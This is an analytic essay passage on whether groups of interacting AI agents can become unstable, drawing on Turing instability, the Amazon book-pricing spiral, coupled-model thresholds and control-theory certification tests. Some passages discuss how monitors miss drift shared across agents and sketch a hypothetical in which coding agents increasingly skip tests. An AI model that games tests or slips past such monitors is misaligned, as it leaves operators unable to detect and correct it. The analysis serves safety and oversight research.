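One-way influence can also produce new behaviour in a group. In *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, Li, Huo and Johnson (2026) ran two identical copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and sorted the output of 200 rounds into categories. One category made up about 4% of a copy's output when it ran alone and about 25% when it received the other copy's messages, even though the sender rarely produced such output. The effect was about as large when they replaced the live sender with a recording from a third copy. The change therefore did not require a feedback loop, and a tester could have found it in a single agent by playing it realistic messages. Better per-agent tests would catch some of what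 people call emergent behaviour.

*Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026), which studies traffic controlled by language models, comes closer to the kind of instability in the general claim. Small differences between the models' decisions grow into large disturbances that are "invisible to local reasoning". The braking rule that keeps each car from hitting the one in front helps to amplify them. The effect requires, among other conditions, that the closed loop amplifies disturbances faster than it damps them, much like a loop gain above one. The mechanism depends on cars following one another in a line, and according to the paper, groups moving in two or three dimensions may behave differently.

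### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

The clearest real example of the general claim predates language models. In the spring of 2011, a member of biologist Michael Eisen's lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on Amazon. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper one for $1,730,045.91. Both prices were higher the next day, and Eisen began to track them, as he recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

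Once a day a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. He thought bordeebook probably had no copy and would have to buy one if a customer ordered it, so it charged more and relied on its better customer ratings to attract buyers.

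Suppose someone had tested each program against a rival whose price stayed fixed. Profnath would have settled at $134.74 with bordeebook held at $134.97, and bordeebook would have settled at $134.97 with profnath held at $106.23. Each program would have been highly stable in this test, because if the tester had changed its price, the next update would have fully restored it.

Together the programs multiplied the price by 1.270589 × 0.9983, or about 1.268, in every round. This loop gain doubles a price about every three days. Early on, Eisen saw bordeebook's price reach 3,536,675.57 dollars. Eight more rounds at the same gain would bring it to 23.7 million dollars, where it peaked on 18 April. The climb from an ordinary price of 134.97 dollars would take about 51 rounds at that gain. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to 106.23 dollars, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's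 soon fell to 134.97 dollars.

The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) called it "an algorithmically induced pricing spiral". Neither seller could have predicted it by inspecting its own program. A markup of 27% drives prices up against a rival that undercuts by 0.17%, but against one that undercuts by 25% the gain would be 0.95, and both prices would sink towards zero. In both cases zero is the only steady state, since no positive price satisfies both rules. Unlike the two shops, which had a price of 20 dollars to return to, these programs set their prices only from each other's, without any reference to what the book cost.

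A language model setting prices would very probably stop raising the price of a secondhand textbook before it reached a million dollars. That would limit the damage, but it wouldn't make the starting price stable. The price would still climb until it was absurd enough for one of the agents to stop raising it, which could take a while for goods without an obvious price, such as computing time or advertising space.

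Turing's mechanism played no part in this, because each seller had a single quantity, its price, and the sellers reacted to each other's prices without any exchange that evened out the difference. The Amazon case therefore supports the general claim but has no bearing on the specific one.

### Nagaraj's threshold for coupled models

How strongly can agents affect one another before a group of them becomes unstable? Nagaraj (2026), in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, answers this exactly for an idealised group. The setting is an institution, such as a bank, that runs several generative models which keep adapting, and that validates each model separately. Each agent $k$ has a state $W^k$, a list of numbers that could summarise how far it has drifted from its validated version. The state changes according to

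$$\frac{dW^k}{dt} = -\alpha W^k + \gamma \sum_j A_{kj}\,(\Phi - W^j) + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate at which an agent corrects itself, $\Phi$ is a target that all the agents share, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the coupling. The coupling matrix $A$ gives the weight that agent $k$ places on each other agent $j$. Each agent's weights add up to one, and it places no weight on itself.

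As in Turing's analysis, the disturbances separate into patterns. Each pattern belongs to an eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $A$, which compares an agent's neighbours with the agent itself. If all the agents deviate alike, $\lambda$ is 1. If every agent's neighbours deviate on average by the same amount in the opposite direction, it is −1. Setting the noise aside, a pattern grows at the rate $-(\alpha+\gamma\lambda)$, so only patterns with a negative $\lambda$ can become unstable. The most negative eigenvalue gives way first, at the critical coupling

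$$\gamma^* = \frac{\alpha}{|\lambda_{\min}|}.$$

With five agents and $\alpha = 0.10$, the threshold depends heavily on the layout:

| Five agents | Most negative eigenvalue | Critical coupling | Critical coupling in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (every pair linked) | −0.25 | 0.40 | 0.404 |
| Ring | −0.809 | 0.124 | 0.120 |
| Star (one hub) | −1 | 0.10 | 0.100 |

In the star, the hub can deviate one way and all the other agents the opposite way, so every pair of neighbours disagrees. In a complete group, some neighbours must agree, because any two agents that deviate the same way are also neighbours. Nagaraj concludes that replacing a central hub with a full mesh quadruples the coupling a group can tolerate, and that the institution should calculate and declare $|\lambda_{\min}|$.

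The difference between the ring and the star is partly an accident of the number five. Neighbours on a ring with an odd number of agents can't all alternate. With a sixth agent they can, and the ring's threshold falls to 0.10, the same as the star's. (The paper states the ordering as a strict one for any number of agents, although Nagaraj acknowledges testing it only for five.)

Nagaraj also gives a more cautious limit, which a firm could prove to a reviewer without revealing how its models are linked. Below this limit, the agents' self-correction always reduces the sum of their squared deviations by more than the coupling adds to it. The cautious limit equals the exact one for the complete group and the ring, but for the star it is 0.08. Between 0.08 and 0.10 the star is stable, but some disturbances grow before they fade.

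### The sign of the coupling

The results depend on the minus sign in the coupling term, which doesn't match Nagaraj's description. The text describes the coupling as a pull towards an average of the shared target and the other agents' states. But the equation contains $-W^j$, so a neighbour rising above the steady state pushes the agent down. This amounts to diffusion run backwards, which widens differences, plus some extra self-correction.

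The outcome changes completely if the agents respond to each other in another way. The table keeps the same matrices and $\alpha = 0.10$:

| When its neighbours deviate, an agent | Growth rate of a pattern | Complete | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moves the opposite way (Nagaraj's equation) | $-\alpha-\gamma\lambda$ | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.10 |
| moves the same way (as the two shops do) | $-\alpha+\gamma\lambda$ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
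| moves towards their average | $-\alpha-\gamma(1-\lambda)$ | always stable | always stable | always stable |

With ordinary averaging there is no threshold, because no eigenvalue of $A$ exceeds 1 and every pattern shrinks at least as fast as $\alpha$. Ordinary averaging is the single-quantity diffusive coupling that could not destabilise the two shops. Including the shared target in the average, as in Nagaraj's sentence, makes the group more stable. If the agents follow one another, there is a threshold, but it is the same for all three layouts, so replacing the hub with a mesh does not change it.

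Agents that push against their neighbours' deviations are plausible. Two purchasing agents that share a warehouse might each cut their orders when the other over-orders, and if both overreact, one ends up ordering far too much and the other almost nothing. Nagaraj starts from a different danger, however, warning in the introduction that models which share training data or a reward signal will all drift in the same direction. In the equation, a disturbance that is the same in every agent dies out faster than any other, at a rate of $\alpha+\gamma$, and stronger coupling speeds up its decay.

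Nagaraj treats drift in a common direction in a separate theorem on "emergent ensemble risk", which involves no coupling between agents. In the simulation, ten independent agents each receive the same small hidden push. An individual monitor raises an alarm at twice an agent's normal level, and none of the ten reaches it. A joint monitor raises an alarm at 1.5 times the group's normal total, and the total reaches about 1.66 times normal. The joint monitor succeeds here because its threshold is lower. If the individual monitors had also used 1.5, nine of the ten agents would have set them off. Pooling does have a statistical advantage, because noise partly cancels over ten agents, so a tighter threshold causes fewer false alarms than it would for a single agent. But this is a reason to add up the readings of separate monitors whether or not the agents interact.

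Nagaraj did not test any of this on trained models. The simulations run the equations themselves, so a simulated threshold of 0.404 against a predicted 0.400 confirms the algebra and the code, as Nagaraj says. Nagaraj also lists assumptions that real models would violate. They don't all correct themselves at the same rate, and their behaviour is, at best, linear only near a steady state. For a real group of agents, testers would have to estimate $\alpha$ and $A$ from observations. They would also have to nudge one agent and see which way its neighbours move, because that determines which row of the table applies and whether there is a threshold.

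## The case that the analogy is too loose

A sceptic can accept what happened to the two Amazon sellers and still doubt that Turing's mechanism has much to do with AI agents. The mechanism requires nearly identical parts that share a steady state. Each part must have at least two quantities, one of which amplifies itself. The exchange between parts must only even out differences, and the quantities must spread at different rates. Calling a group of agents a "Turing system" is only a metaphor unless someone has shown that it meets all these conditions.

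### Looking for the conditions among AI agents

Companies run many copies of one model, but these copies are not necessarily near-identical parts, because they behave differently once they have different instructions, tools and histories. A market also contains agents from several companies. Small differences matter little, since the eigenvalues change only gradually as the parts become less alike, but large differences can reverse the effect of coupling. In *Stability and complexity in model meta-ecosystems*, Gravel, Massol and Leibold (2016) added movement between habitats to random models of ecosystems and found that the conditions for stability became easier to meet in proportion to the number of ecologically distinct habitats.

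A shared steady state is harder to find, because an agent that fixes a bug and stops has no condition to return to. One could instead measure a continuing flow of work, such as by the length of a queue or the share of code changes that skip a test, but would then have to disturb that number and see whether it returns to its earlier level. Anthropic's accounts of its pricing game and the flooded queue describe no such test.

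The sceptic's case is airtight if one number describes each agent and the agents are joined by averaging. Let agent $i$ deviate from the steady state by $u_i$, correct itself at a rate $\alpha_i$, and move towards each other agent $j$ with some weight $w_{ij}$:

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\alpha_i u_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\,(u_j - u_i), \qquad \alpha_i > 0,\; w_{ij} \ge 0.$$

Take whichever agent is furthest from the steady state, and suppose it is too high. No other agent is higher, so averaging can only pull it down, and its own correction pulls it down as well. If it is too low, both push it up. The largest deviation in the group therefore always shrinks. This holds for any number of agents in any layout, even if they correct themselves at different rates, listen in one direction only, or change whom they listen to. (It does assume that they react without delay. Agents that compare themselves using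 stale figures can overshoot, but then the delay is to blame and not Turing's mechanism.)

A Turing instability with two quantities requires one of them to amplify itself. Among coding agents, this might be the habit of writing sloppy code, because an agent that finds sloppy code in a file tends to write more of it. To show that the habit amplifies itself, researchers would have to hold constant whatever restrains it and check that a small increase then grows, rather than just observe that agents repeat themselves.

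The sceptic could also object that an agent keeps the content of a message it sends, whereas a molecule that leaves a cell is gone. Turing's argument applies in both cases, because it only needs the receiver to move in proportion to its difference from the sender. *Topology-driven instabilities* (Asllani, Challenger and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two versions of the exchange, one for substances and one for information. With one-way links, the version for information is less demanding, because the uniform steady state survives on any network, whereas for substances each node's incoming links have to balance its outgoing ones.

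A better objection is that agents often don't respond to a message by becoming more like its sender. Diffusive coupling makes two copies more alike, and copies already in the same state have no effect on each other. In Li, Huo and Johnson's experiment, one copy of GPT-2 pushed another towards a kind of output that the sender rarely produced, so the influence wasn't diffusive.

The sceptic's case is weakest on the requirement for unequal spreading rates. This requirement is hard to meet in chemistry, because molecules of similar size diffuse at similar speeds. Among agents, a notice can reach a thousand at once, while a habit may pass from one codebase to another only when somebody copies a file.

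### How special the numbers have to be

Having the right ingredients isn't enough, because the numbers have to be right too. Haas and Goldstein (2020), in *Turing's diffusive threshold in random reaction-diffusion systems*, filled Jacobians with random numbers and calculated how unequal the spreading rates would have to be for an instability. Let $R$ be the largest entry of the Jacobian divided by the smallest, ignoring signs. With two substances, the required ratio of spreading rates can be as high as

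$$\left(R + \sqrt{R^2-1}\right)^2,$$

which is nearly 400 for $R=10$. Haas and Goldstein counted a required ratio below 5 as physically achievable (an arbitrary cutoff, as they say), and very few random systems qualified unless $R$ was small. Turing's cells are of this unusual kind. Their entries of 5, 6, 6 and 7 give $R=1.4$ and a ceiling of about 5.7, and the ratio they actually need is 1.96.

With three to six substances, the required ratio of diffusion rates is more likely to be achievable than with two, and a system that is stable without diffusion is more likely to become unstable with it. Haas and Goldstein found that Turing instabilities remain rare overall, mainly because few large random systems have a stable steady state at all. The safety question is about agents that are each stable alone, so the relevant figure is the share of stable systems that become unstable, which rises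 with the number of substances.

Scholes, Schnoerr and colleagues ran a much larger search in *A comprehensive network atlas reveals that Turing patterns are common*. They tested 7,625 wiring diagrams for two or three substances under about 300 billion combinations of settings. The diagrams show which substance promotes or inhibits which, not how cells are connected. Of the diagrams in which two substances spread, more than 61% could produce a Turing instability under some settings, but a small change in the settings usually destroyed it. Ahmad Shaberi, Kappassov and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal network sizes for most robust Turing patterns*, put the share of those settings that produce Turing patterns at around 0.1%.

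Ahmad Shaberi and colleagues are themselves more optimistic about finding the instability. They sampled random systems of up to 100 quantities, two of which could spread, and found that the instability was most common in systems of about five. In one survey, its classic form appeared in at most 3.6% of the systems. They also give a figure of 13.86% for systems of five, but this seems to be the share of all unstable systems that had five quantities, not how often a system of five is unstable. When many quantities were private, meaning they did not spread, the two that did spread no longer had to do so at different rates. This is presumably because the private quantities, with a spreading rate of zero, already provide the needed difference in rates. AI agents also keep most of their state private, which gives the analogy some support.

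These percentages depend on how the researchers drew their random numbers, and nobody builds a deployment by drawing a Jacobian at random, so they don't give the probability that a given deployment is unstable. Still, the narrow range of parameters that produces instability supports the sceptic's case. Evolution could reach that range over many generations if patterned embryos survived better. No one is tuning a fleet of purchasing agents to reach it, so an operator could only do so by accident, while adjusting the system for some other purpose.

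### An instability that leaves no pattern

Turing's result describes how a disturbance begins to grow. It doesn't guarantee a lasting pattern, though people often assume that one follows. Krause, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Turing instabilities are not enough to ensure pattern formation*, built four models that each had a second stable uniform state. They varied every setting by up to 5% and ran thousands of simulations. Depending on the model, 86% to 100% of the runs that began with a Turing instability formed a pattern only briefly, then settled into a different uniform state.

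Krause and colleagues came across this behaviour in one model and designed the other three to reproduce it, so those percentages are weak evidence of how common it is. The survey by Scholes and colleagues is a better guide. Among systems with several stable states and a Turing instability, 4% or 14% formed no pattern, depending on how the substances regulated one another.

A temporary pattern can be a problem for someone running AI agents, even though it wouldn't explain a zebra's stripes. If the agents briefly diverge and then all settle into the same new state, a monitor that checks for disagreement between them will find nothing wrong, even though the group is no longer in the state its operator tested.

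### One-way links and large systems

Agents often influence each other in one direction only. A planning agent instructs its subagents, and thousands of agents may read a file that only a few can edit. This difference from Turing's model, in which exchange runs both ways, doesn't necessarily strengthen the sceptic's case. Asllani and colleagues showed that one-way links can destabilise systems that would be stable on every two-way network.

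For example, with Turing's exchange rates and his instability setting at $I=-0.3$, his cells are stable on any two-way network. In a two-way ring of four, the slowest-decaying disturbance decays at a rate of 0.3. If the ring is instead one-way, so that each cell adjusts only to the one before it, at a rate of 1 for X and 9 for Y, the total strength of the exchange is unchanged, but a disturbance travels round the ring and grows at a rate of about 0.1. The network's eigenvalues $L$ are now complex, and the determinant condition for two-way networks no longer determines whether the cells are stable.

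Even with one-way links, a system with two quantities that both damp themselves remains stable, by the condition that Asllani and colleagues derive. One-way links can also suppress a pattern, as in an example from *Turing instability and pattern formation on directed networks* (2022). Dorchain, Segnou and colleagues studied interactions within groups where some members send and others receive. In *Impact of directionality on the emergence of Turing patterns* (2024), they found instability over a much broader range of settings than in the symmetric case.

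Agents may also change which other agents they respond to. In *Turing patterns on adaptive networks* (Dorchain, Jenifer and Carletti, 2025), the strength of each link depends on the state of the nodes it joins. This doesn't affect Turing's calculation near the steady state, but later some links can weaken to nothing, and the network may break into small groups that keep a pattern they could never have formed by themselves. Reconnecting with the same few neighbours would then not reliably undo the pattern. The layout of a fixed network also matters. In *Effect of clustering on Turing instability in complex networks*, Pranesh, Jaiswal and Gupta (2024) found that making a node's neighbours more likely to be linked to each other could trigger the instability while the average number of links stayed the same.

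Agents may have hundreds of internal quantities, none of them neatly an activator or an inhibitor. Baron and Galla (2020) studied a similar case in *Dispersal-induced instability in complex ecosystems*. They started from Robert May's 1970s model of an ecosystem with random interactions. May had found that such an ecosystem loses stability when its complexity (the number of species times the chance that two of them interact times the variance of the interactions) exceeds 1. Baron and Galla divided the species into predators and prey, let each group move between places at its own rate, and calculated the eigenvalues.

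Movement made some otherwise stable ecosystems unstable. In more complex ecosystems, this happened at a lower ratio between the two groups' movement rates. In a simulation of 100 species, the populations kept changing erratically instead of settling into a fixed pattern. The species didn't need to be individually tuned, but the two groups had to differ. If every species had the same statistics and moved at the same rate, movement could only stabilise the ecosystem.

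The sceptic can answer by citing *Will a large complex system form Turing patterns?*, in which Piskovsky and Maini found that diffusion-driven instability is not enough to explain patterns in large random systems. Adding attraction or repulsion between the components produced patterns reliably. So if a large group of agents splits into camps, diffusion may be a poor first guess at the cause. All of these extensions also keep two of the sceptic's conditions, that the places are identical and that they share a steady state.

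### A social model

The closest application of these ideas to a society of agents is the opinion model in *Diffusion-driven pattern formation in an opinion dynamical network model* (Mauch and Gross, 2026). Each node of the network is a community, such as a village, and the two quantities are the numbers of people there who hold opinions X and Y. People sometimes switch opinion spontaneously. They also switch when they meet two others who both disagree with them, which favours the locally more common opinion. People occasionally move to a neighbouring community, and holders of X and Y may move at different rates.

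If holders of opinions X and Y move equally often, every community ends up with the same mix. Mauch and Gross proved that unequal rates can destabilise this uniform mix, provided that holders of the minority opinion move more. Their main example has 50 communities that start with 15 people each. Holders of X are in the minority and move 15 times as readily as holders of Y. With these settings, the uniform mix is about 11% X and is unstable. The simulations ended with "minority pockets", communities in which X had become the majority opinion. The pockets also appeared when they simulated individual people with random events, although in different places from run to run.

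The majority opinion, Y, acts as Turing's activator here. If the number of X holders stays constant, a few extra holders of Y in a community win over still more. X holders are mobile and move into communities where X is scarce. They oppose the spread of Y there, but leave fewer opponents of Y in other communities. The instability also needs a loosely connected network. With these settings, it cannot occur if the number of communities multiplied by the longest path between any two is below about 10.

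This answers the complaint that Turing's conditions make sense only for chemicals, since here they describe people who persuade each other and move house. But it doesn't show that any society meets those conditions. Mauch and Gross chose the 15-to-1 ratio rather than estimating it from data. In their model people move, while in a deployment it would mostly be messages that move, although an operator who reassigns agents between teams would come close to the model.

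### A hypothesis about teams of coding agents

Here is one way in which AI agents could meet the conditions. It is a hypothesis, and the numbers are invented. Two teams of identical agents work on separate codebases. In each, a small and steady share of the changes skip a test. The habit reinforces itself, because agents that find untested code around them skip more tests. Skipped tests also lead a reviewing agent to write warnings in a notes file, and agents that read more warnings skip fewer tests. Write $h$ for a team's excess of skipped tests and $w$ for its excess of warnings, in suitable units and with time in weeks:

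$$\frac{dh}{dt} = 0.2h - 0.6w, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = 0.6h - w.$$

A team with its own notes file is stable, with both eigenvalues at −0.4. Suppose the operator lets warnings, but not the habit, spread between the two files at a rate $\nu$, hoping that each team will learn from the other's mistakes.

| Rate at which warnings spread | Growth rate of the difference between teams |
|---|---|
| 0 (separate files) | −0.4 |
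| 0.2 | −0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.13 |
| One common file | +0.2 |

When the two teams share a file, the warnings reflect their average behaviour. The team that skips more tests than usual gets too few warnings and becomes sloppier, while the more careful team gets too many and becomes even more careful. The gap between them doubles about every three and a half weeks. The average doesn't change, so a dashboard showing only the total number of skipped tests would at first show no change.

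The operator could keep the warnings at their usual level and raise one team's rate of skipped tests. If the rate falls back by itself, the habit doesn't amplify itself and this mechanism is refuted. The hypothesis is also wrong if the teams' rates stay similar both with separate files and with a common one. If the rates diverge even with separate files, each team was already unstable and sharing didn't cause the divergence. The habit might also spread too easily between teams. In this example, the instability disappears if the habit passes between them at more than 0.1 per week, however fast the warnings spread.

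The mechanism is most likely to fail because warnings, unlike molecules, can be addressed to a specific team, and a capable language model would probably ignore one meant for another team. It would then need a signal that agents can't attribute to a particular team, such as a single score for the whole company or a shared limit on how many changes they may submit.

### What the objections leave standing

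Such doubts considerably weaken the specific claim, but not the general claim, which the Amazon sellers' runaway prices support independently of Turing's mechanism.

One of the sceptic's best points makes the general claim more worrying. Turing's conditions are demanding because he allowed his cells only an exchange that evens out differences, which does not easily cause instability. If agents' messages can do more than even out differences, as they did with GPT-2, that restriction does not apply to them. Agents that overreact to each other, as the two shops did, can become unstable without a second quantity or unequal spreading rates.

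## The case that agents can be certified one by one

A tester can measure how strongly a single agent reacts to others. Control engineers have relied on this kind of measurement for decades. They test each part by itself, measuring both whether it settles down and how it responds to its surroundings, and they allow only connections that obey a rule matched to the test. On this view, developers can keep testing agents one at a time if they also measure how each agent responds to others and control how the agents connect.

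### Holding one quantity fixed

Turing's cell is stable in isolation at $I=2$. But if the tester holds Y at its steady level, adding or removing it as needed, and nudges X up, the excess X grows at a rate of 5, doubling every 0.14 time units, as it did in the cells that shared a pool. This test on a single cell therefore shows that a neighbour that drains Y away could make the cell unstable.

The test is conservative. With Y held fixed, X grows at a rate of $3+I$, so a cell fails whenever $I$ is above −3, although Turing's pair is unstable only when $I$ is above 0. A cell with $I=-1$ would fail, but coupling could destabilise it only if Y spread more than 25 times as fast as X. A tester who doesn't know what the cell's neighbours will be has to allow for that possibility.

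For two quantities, passing this test is a guarantee. Suppose that a cell is stable alone and that neither quantity amplifies itself, so that $a\le 0$ and $d\le 0$. Diffusive coupling can destabilise a pattern only by making the determinant of $J-LD$ negative, and that determinant is

$$(ad-bc) + (-\nu a-\mu d)\,L + \mu\nu L^2.$$

The first term is positive because the cell is stable on its own, and the other two can't be negative, so every pattern fades, whatever the exchange rates and the number of cells. Conversely, if $a$ is positive, keeping X in place and letting Y spread fast enough makes the determinant negative. The test therefore rejects only cells that some coupling would destabilise.

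Ofir and Margaliot (2026), in *Orthant-Monotonic Norms and Additive D-Stability*, give nearly the same condition (they require both self-effects to be strictly negative, but zero also works for one of them). They illustrate it with

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -3 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is stable until someone adds damping of more than 1 to the second quantity alone. That quantity was restraining the first, and the damping weakens the restraint. A well-meant safeguard on an agent could do the same.

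The guarantee depends on the cells being identical. It can fail for two different types of cell in which both quantities decay at a rate of 1. In the first type, Y also raises X at a rate of 4, and in the second, X raises Y at a rate of 4. Each cell is stable and passes the test. When the two are joined so that both quantities cross between them at a rate of 1, deviations grow at a rate of about 0.24. Extra X leaks from the first cell into the second, where it produces Y, which leaks back and produces more X. Neither cell contains this loop, so no test of the internal workings of either one could find it. Agents from two companies could combine in the same way.

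### More than two quantities

With more quantities, a tester can hold some fixed and check whether the rest, called a subsystem, settle down. Satnoianu, Menzinger and Maini concluded in *Turing instabilities in general systems* (2000) that diffusion can destabilise a stable cell if and only if the cell has an unstable subsystem. They classified instabilities by the size of the smallest unstable subsystem, which may contain two or more substances because substances can amplify one another even if none amplifies itself.

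If a subsystem is unstable, letting everything outside it spread very fast while its own quantities do not spread exposes the instability, however many quantities the cell has. A cell whose subsystems are all stable is safe if it has at most three quantities, but may not be if it has more. Ge and Arcak (2009), in *A New Sufficient Condition for Additive D-Stability*, report that Wang and Li (2001), in *Diffusion-Driven Instability in Reaction-Diffusion Systems*, proved a test of this kind sufficient for up to three quantities. Ge and Arcak add a further condition for larger systems. Münnich, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Instability mechanisms and far-from-equilibrium patterns in reaction-diffusion-ODE systems*, state that with four or more quantities, diffusion can destabilise a cell whose subsystems are all stable.

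*General conditions for Turing and wave instabilities in reaction-diffusion systems* (Villar-Sepúlveda and Champneys, 2026) repeats the mistaken claim for any number of quantities. The paper also proves that if all the subsystems are stable, no eigenvalue can pass through zero as the exchange rates change. Any instability that the subsystem test misses must therefore begin as an oscillation.

Miyazako and colleagues studied three-quantity agents that were stable both alone and with the shared substance held constant. The rule for three quantities also applies to these agents, so they must have an unstable subsystem. Finding it requires holding one of the *private* quantities fixed, which someone testing from outside may be unable to do. The number of subsystems is another obstacle, since an agent with ten quantities has 1,022.

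A different single-cell test works for any number of quantities. Münnich and colleagues show that diffusion can't destabilise a cell if some set of positive weights, one for each quantity, makes the weighted sum of squared deviations always shrink. Diffusion can't destabilise a mixture of different makes either, if the same weights work for all of them and the exchange runs equally in both directions. In the example with two makes, no weights work for both, because the first make needs a weight on Y more than four times the weight on X, and the second needs the reverse. A cell can fail this test even if diffusion can't destabilise it, and according to Ofir and Margaliot an exact test is known only for small systems.

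### The small-gain theorem

These tests all require a list of what is inside the part, but the *small-gain theorem* requires only the part's *gain*, the largest possible ratio of the size of its response to the size of the input that caused it.

Suppose that a pricing agent has a gain of 1.6 and a purchasing agent has a gain of 0.5, and that each responds to the other. A disturbance of size 1 reaches the pricing agent. It responds by at most 1.6, the purchasing agent turns that into at most 0.8, and the next trip round brings back at most 0.64. The pricing agent therefore receives at most

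$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.8} = 5$$

in total, and the disturbance dies away. In general, a loop of stable parts is stable if the product of their gains is below one. The parts can be nonlinear and quite unlike each other, and delays do no harm, because a delayed response is no larger than a prompt one.

The theorem requires a limit on each agent's combined response to the others. The two shops are stable if each follows its rival at a rate of 0.3, since each corrects itself at 0.5. If a third identical shop joins, each follows two rivals at 0.3. When all three prices are a dollar too high, each shop faces an upward push of 0.6 against a correction of 0.5, so the error grows even though the agents themselves have not changed.

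A safer rule requires each agent's total response to all the others to be smaller than its self-correction. The agent furthest from the steady state is then pulled back more strongly than it is pushed away. This works for any number of agents in any arrangement, and each vendor can check it without knowing the rest of the network. But each agent has to divide a fixed amount of responsiveness among its partners instead of responding to each new one at full strength.

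The small-gain theorem also fails to certify many stable groups, because it takes into account the size of a response but not its direction. Ge and Arcak discuss rings in which each quantity damps itself and affects the next, and the loop as a whole opposes a disturbance. With three quantities that decay equally fast, the ring is stable up to a loop gain of 8, but the theorem can certify it only below 1.

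### Passivity

*Passivity* takes direction into account. The idea comes from electrical circuits, where a resistor or a capacitor can use up or store energy but can't generate any. For a shop's agent with deviation $u$ and a push $f$ from other agents,

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -0.5\,u + f.$$

We can treat $S=u^2/2$ as stored energy. It changes at a rate of $-0.5u^2+fu$, which is never more than $fu$, the rate at which energy is supplied from outside. A part is passive if such an $S$ exists for it.

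Two of these agents start at deviations of 3 and 1, linked by an exchange that pulls each towards the other at a strength of 10. The exchange pushes the first down at 20 and the second up at 20, so it supplies $-20\times3+20\times1=-40$. The agents' own corrections remove another 5, so the total stored, which starts at 5, initially falls at a rate of 45. An exchange of strength $k$ between deviations $u$ and $v$ always supplies $-k(u-v)^2$, which can't be positive, so passive agents stay stable regardless of the number or strength of such links. The small-gain theorem couldn't have certified this pair, because each agent has a gain of 2 and the exchange has a gain of 20.

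In return, passivity places strict conditions on the connections. Both shops are passive, but together they are unstable when each follows the other's price at a rate of 0.7, because following isn't an exchange that evens out differences. When both prices are a dollar too high, the links supply 1.4 and the agents' corrections remove only 1.

Delay also breaks the guarantee. If the agents linked at a strength of 10 per hour act on a difference more than about five minutes old, they overshoot and the swings grow. Below a strength of 0.25, no delay can destabilise them, which is exactly the limit given by the small-gain theorem. An engineer can therefore either keep the links weak or keep the delays short.

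In 1978 the control theorists Peter Moylan and David Hill brought both rules into one framework. Each part has an inequality relating its inputs, its outputs and what it stores, and the test is whether these inequalities, combined with how the parts are connected, guarantee that the total stored decreases. In a 2016 book, Murat Arcak, Chris Meissen and Andrew Packard described how to search for suitable inequalities by computer, which helps when no single standard rule fits every part.

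### Cars and power converters

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen distance behind the one in front. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. A lead car changed speed on a schedule while one car followed it under cruise control. To each car's behaviour the researchers fitted the equation

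$$\text{acceleration} = k_1(\text{gap} - \eta - Tv) + k_2(v_{\text{lead}} - v),$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $T$ the time gap it tries to keep and $\eta$ its gap at a standstill. They also allowed for a sensor delay of up to a second.

A line of cars is *string stable* if a slowdown shrinks as it passes back from car to car. Without the delay, a line of identical cars is string stable when $k_1T^2+2k_2T$ is at least 2. The fitted parameters for the seven models, at their closest and widest following settings, give values between 0.30 and 0.89. With the delay, Gunter and colleagues found every model string unstable at both settings. Researchers had already proposed string-stable designs, but none of these cars had one.

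A test with a real line of cars confirmed the danger found in the single-car tests, which had somewhat understated it. Seven identical cars followed a lead car that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each braked harder than the one ahead, and the 6 mph slowdown grew to 25 mph at the last car, where the cruise control switched off and the driver took over. The fitted equation had predicted about 21 mph. On average, each car magnified the slowdown by about 23%, compared with a predicted 20%.

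(This isn't instability in the eigenvalue sense. Influence runs only backwards along the line, so there is no loop, and once the leader holds its speed a car that is stable alone settles down again. The harm comes from gains above one that compound. Gain also depends on how quickly the speed varies, which is why Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, found that a moderately long line of string-unstable cars can still damp some disturbances.)

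Power engineers go further and require a part to pass the single-part test before it is connected. Many converters draw constant power, so when the supply voltage dips they draw more current, which can pull the voltage down further. A converter drawing 40 kilowatts at 400 volts responds to small changes like a resistance of −4 ohms. The problem can't appear on a laboratory supply whose voltage never changes. In 1976 the engineer R. D. Middlebrook proposed keeping the supply's impedance (the change in its voltage per ampere of change in current) below the converter's at every frequency. This is the small-gain theorem, with the ratio of the two impedances as the loop gain.

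With a supply cable that has a resistance of 0.2 ohms, the ratio is only 0.05 for slow changes. But if the cable also has an inductance of 1 millihenry and the converter has an input capacitor of 0.5 millifarads, the two resonate at about 225 hertz. At that frequency the supply's impedance, counting the capacitor, reaches about 10 ohms, so the ratio rises to 2.5 and the voltage starts to swing. A capacitor four times as large lowers the peak to about 2.6 ohms and makes the system stable.

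Engineers make similar comparisons for solar and wind converters that join a grid. Where a limit on the size of the response alone is too strict, they also check its timing. The manufacturer can measure the converter's response on a test bench. The grid's response changes whenever a line goes out of service or another converter connects, so the certificate has to cover a range of grid conditions, and someone has to keep the actual grid within that range.

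### Putting a bound on a language model

Calculating an AI agent's gain requires a way to measure the size of its inputs and outputs. This is easy for prices or orders but harder for text, since adding the word "not" to a message can reverse what the reader does. Even when inputs and outputs are numbers, the gain can be unlimited. For example, if an agent is told to buy below 20 dollars and refuse above it, a one-cent drop across that threshold will trigger an entire purchase. It is still possible to limit the size of the swings, which may be enough in practice, but this guarantees less than a return to the steady state.

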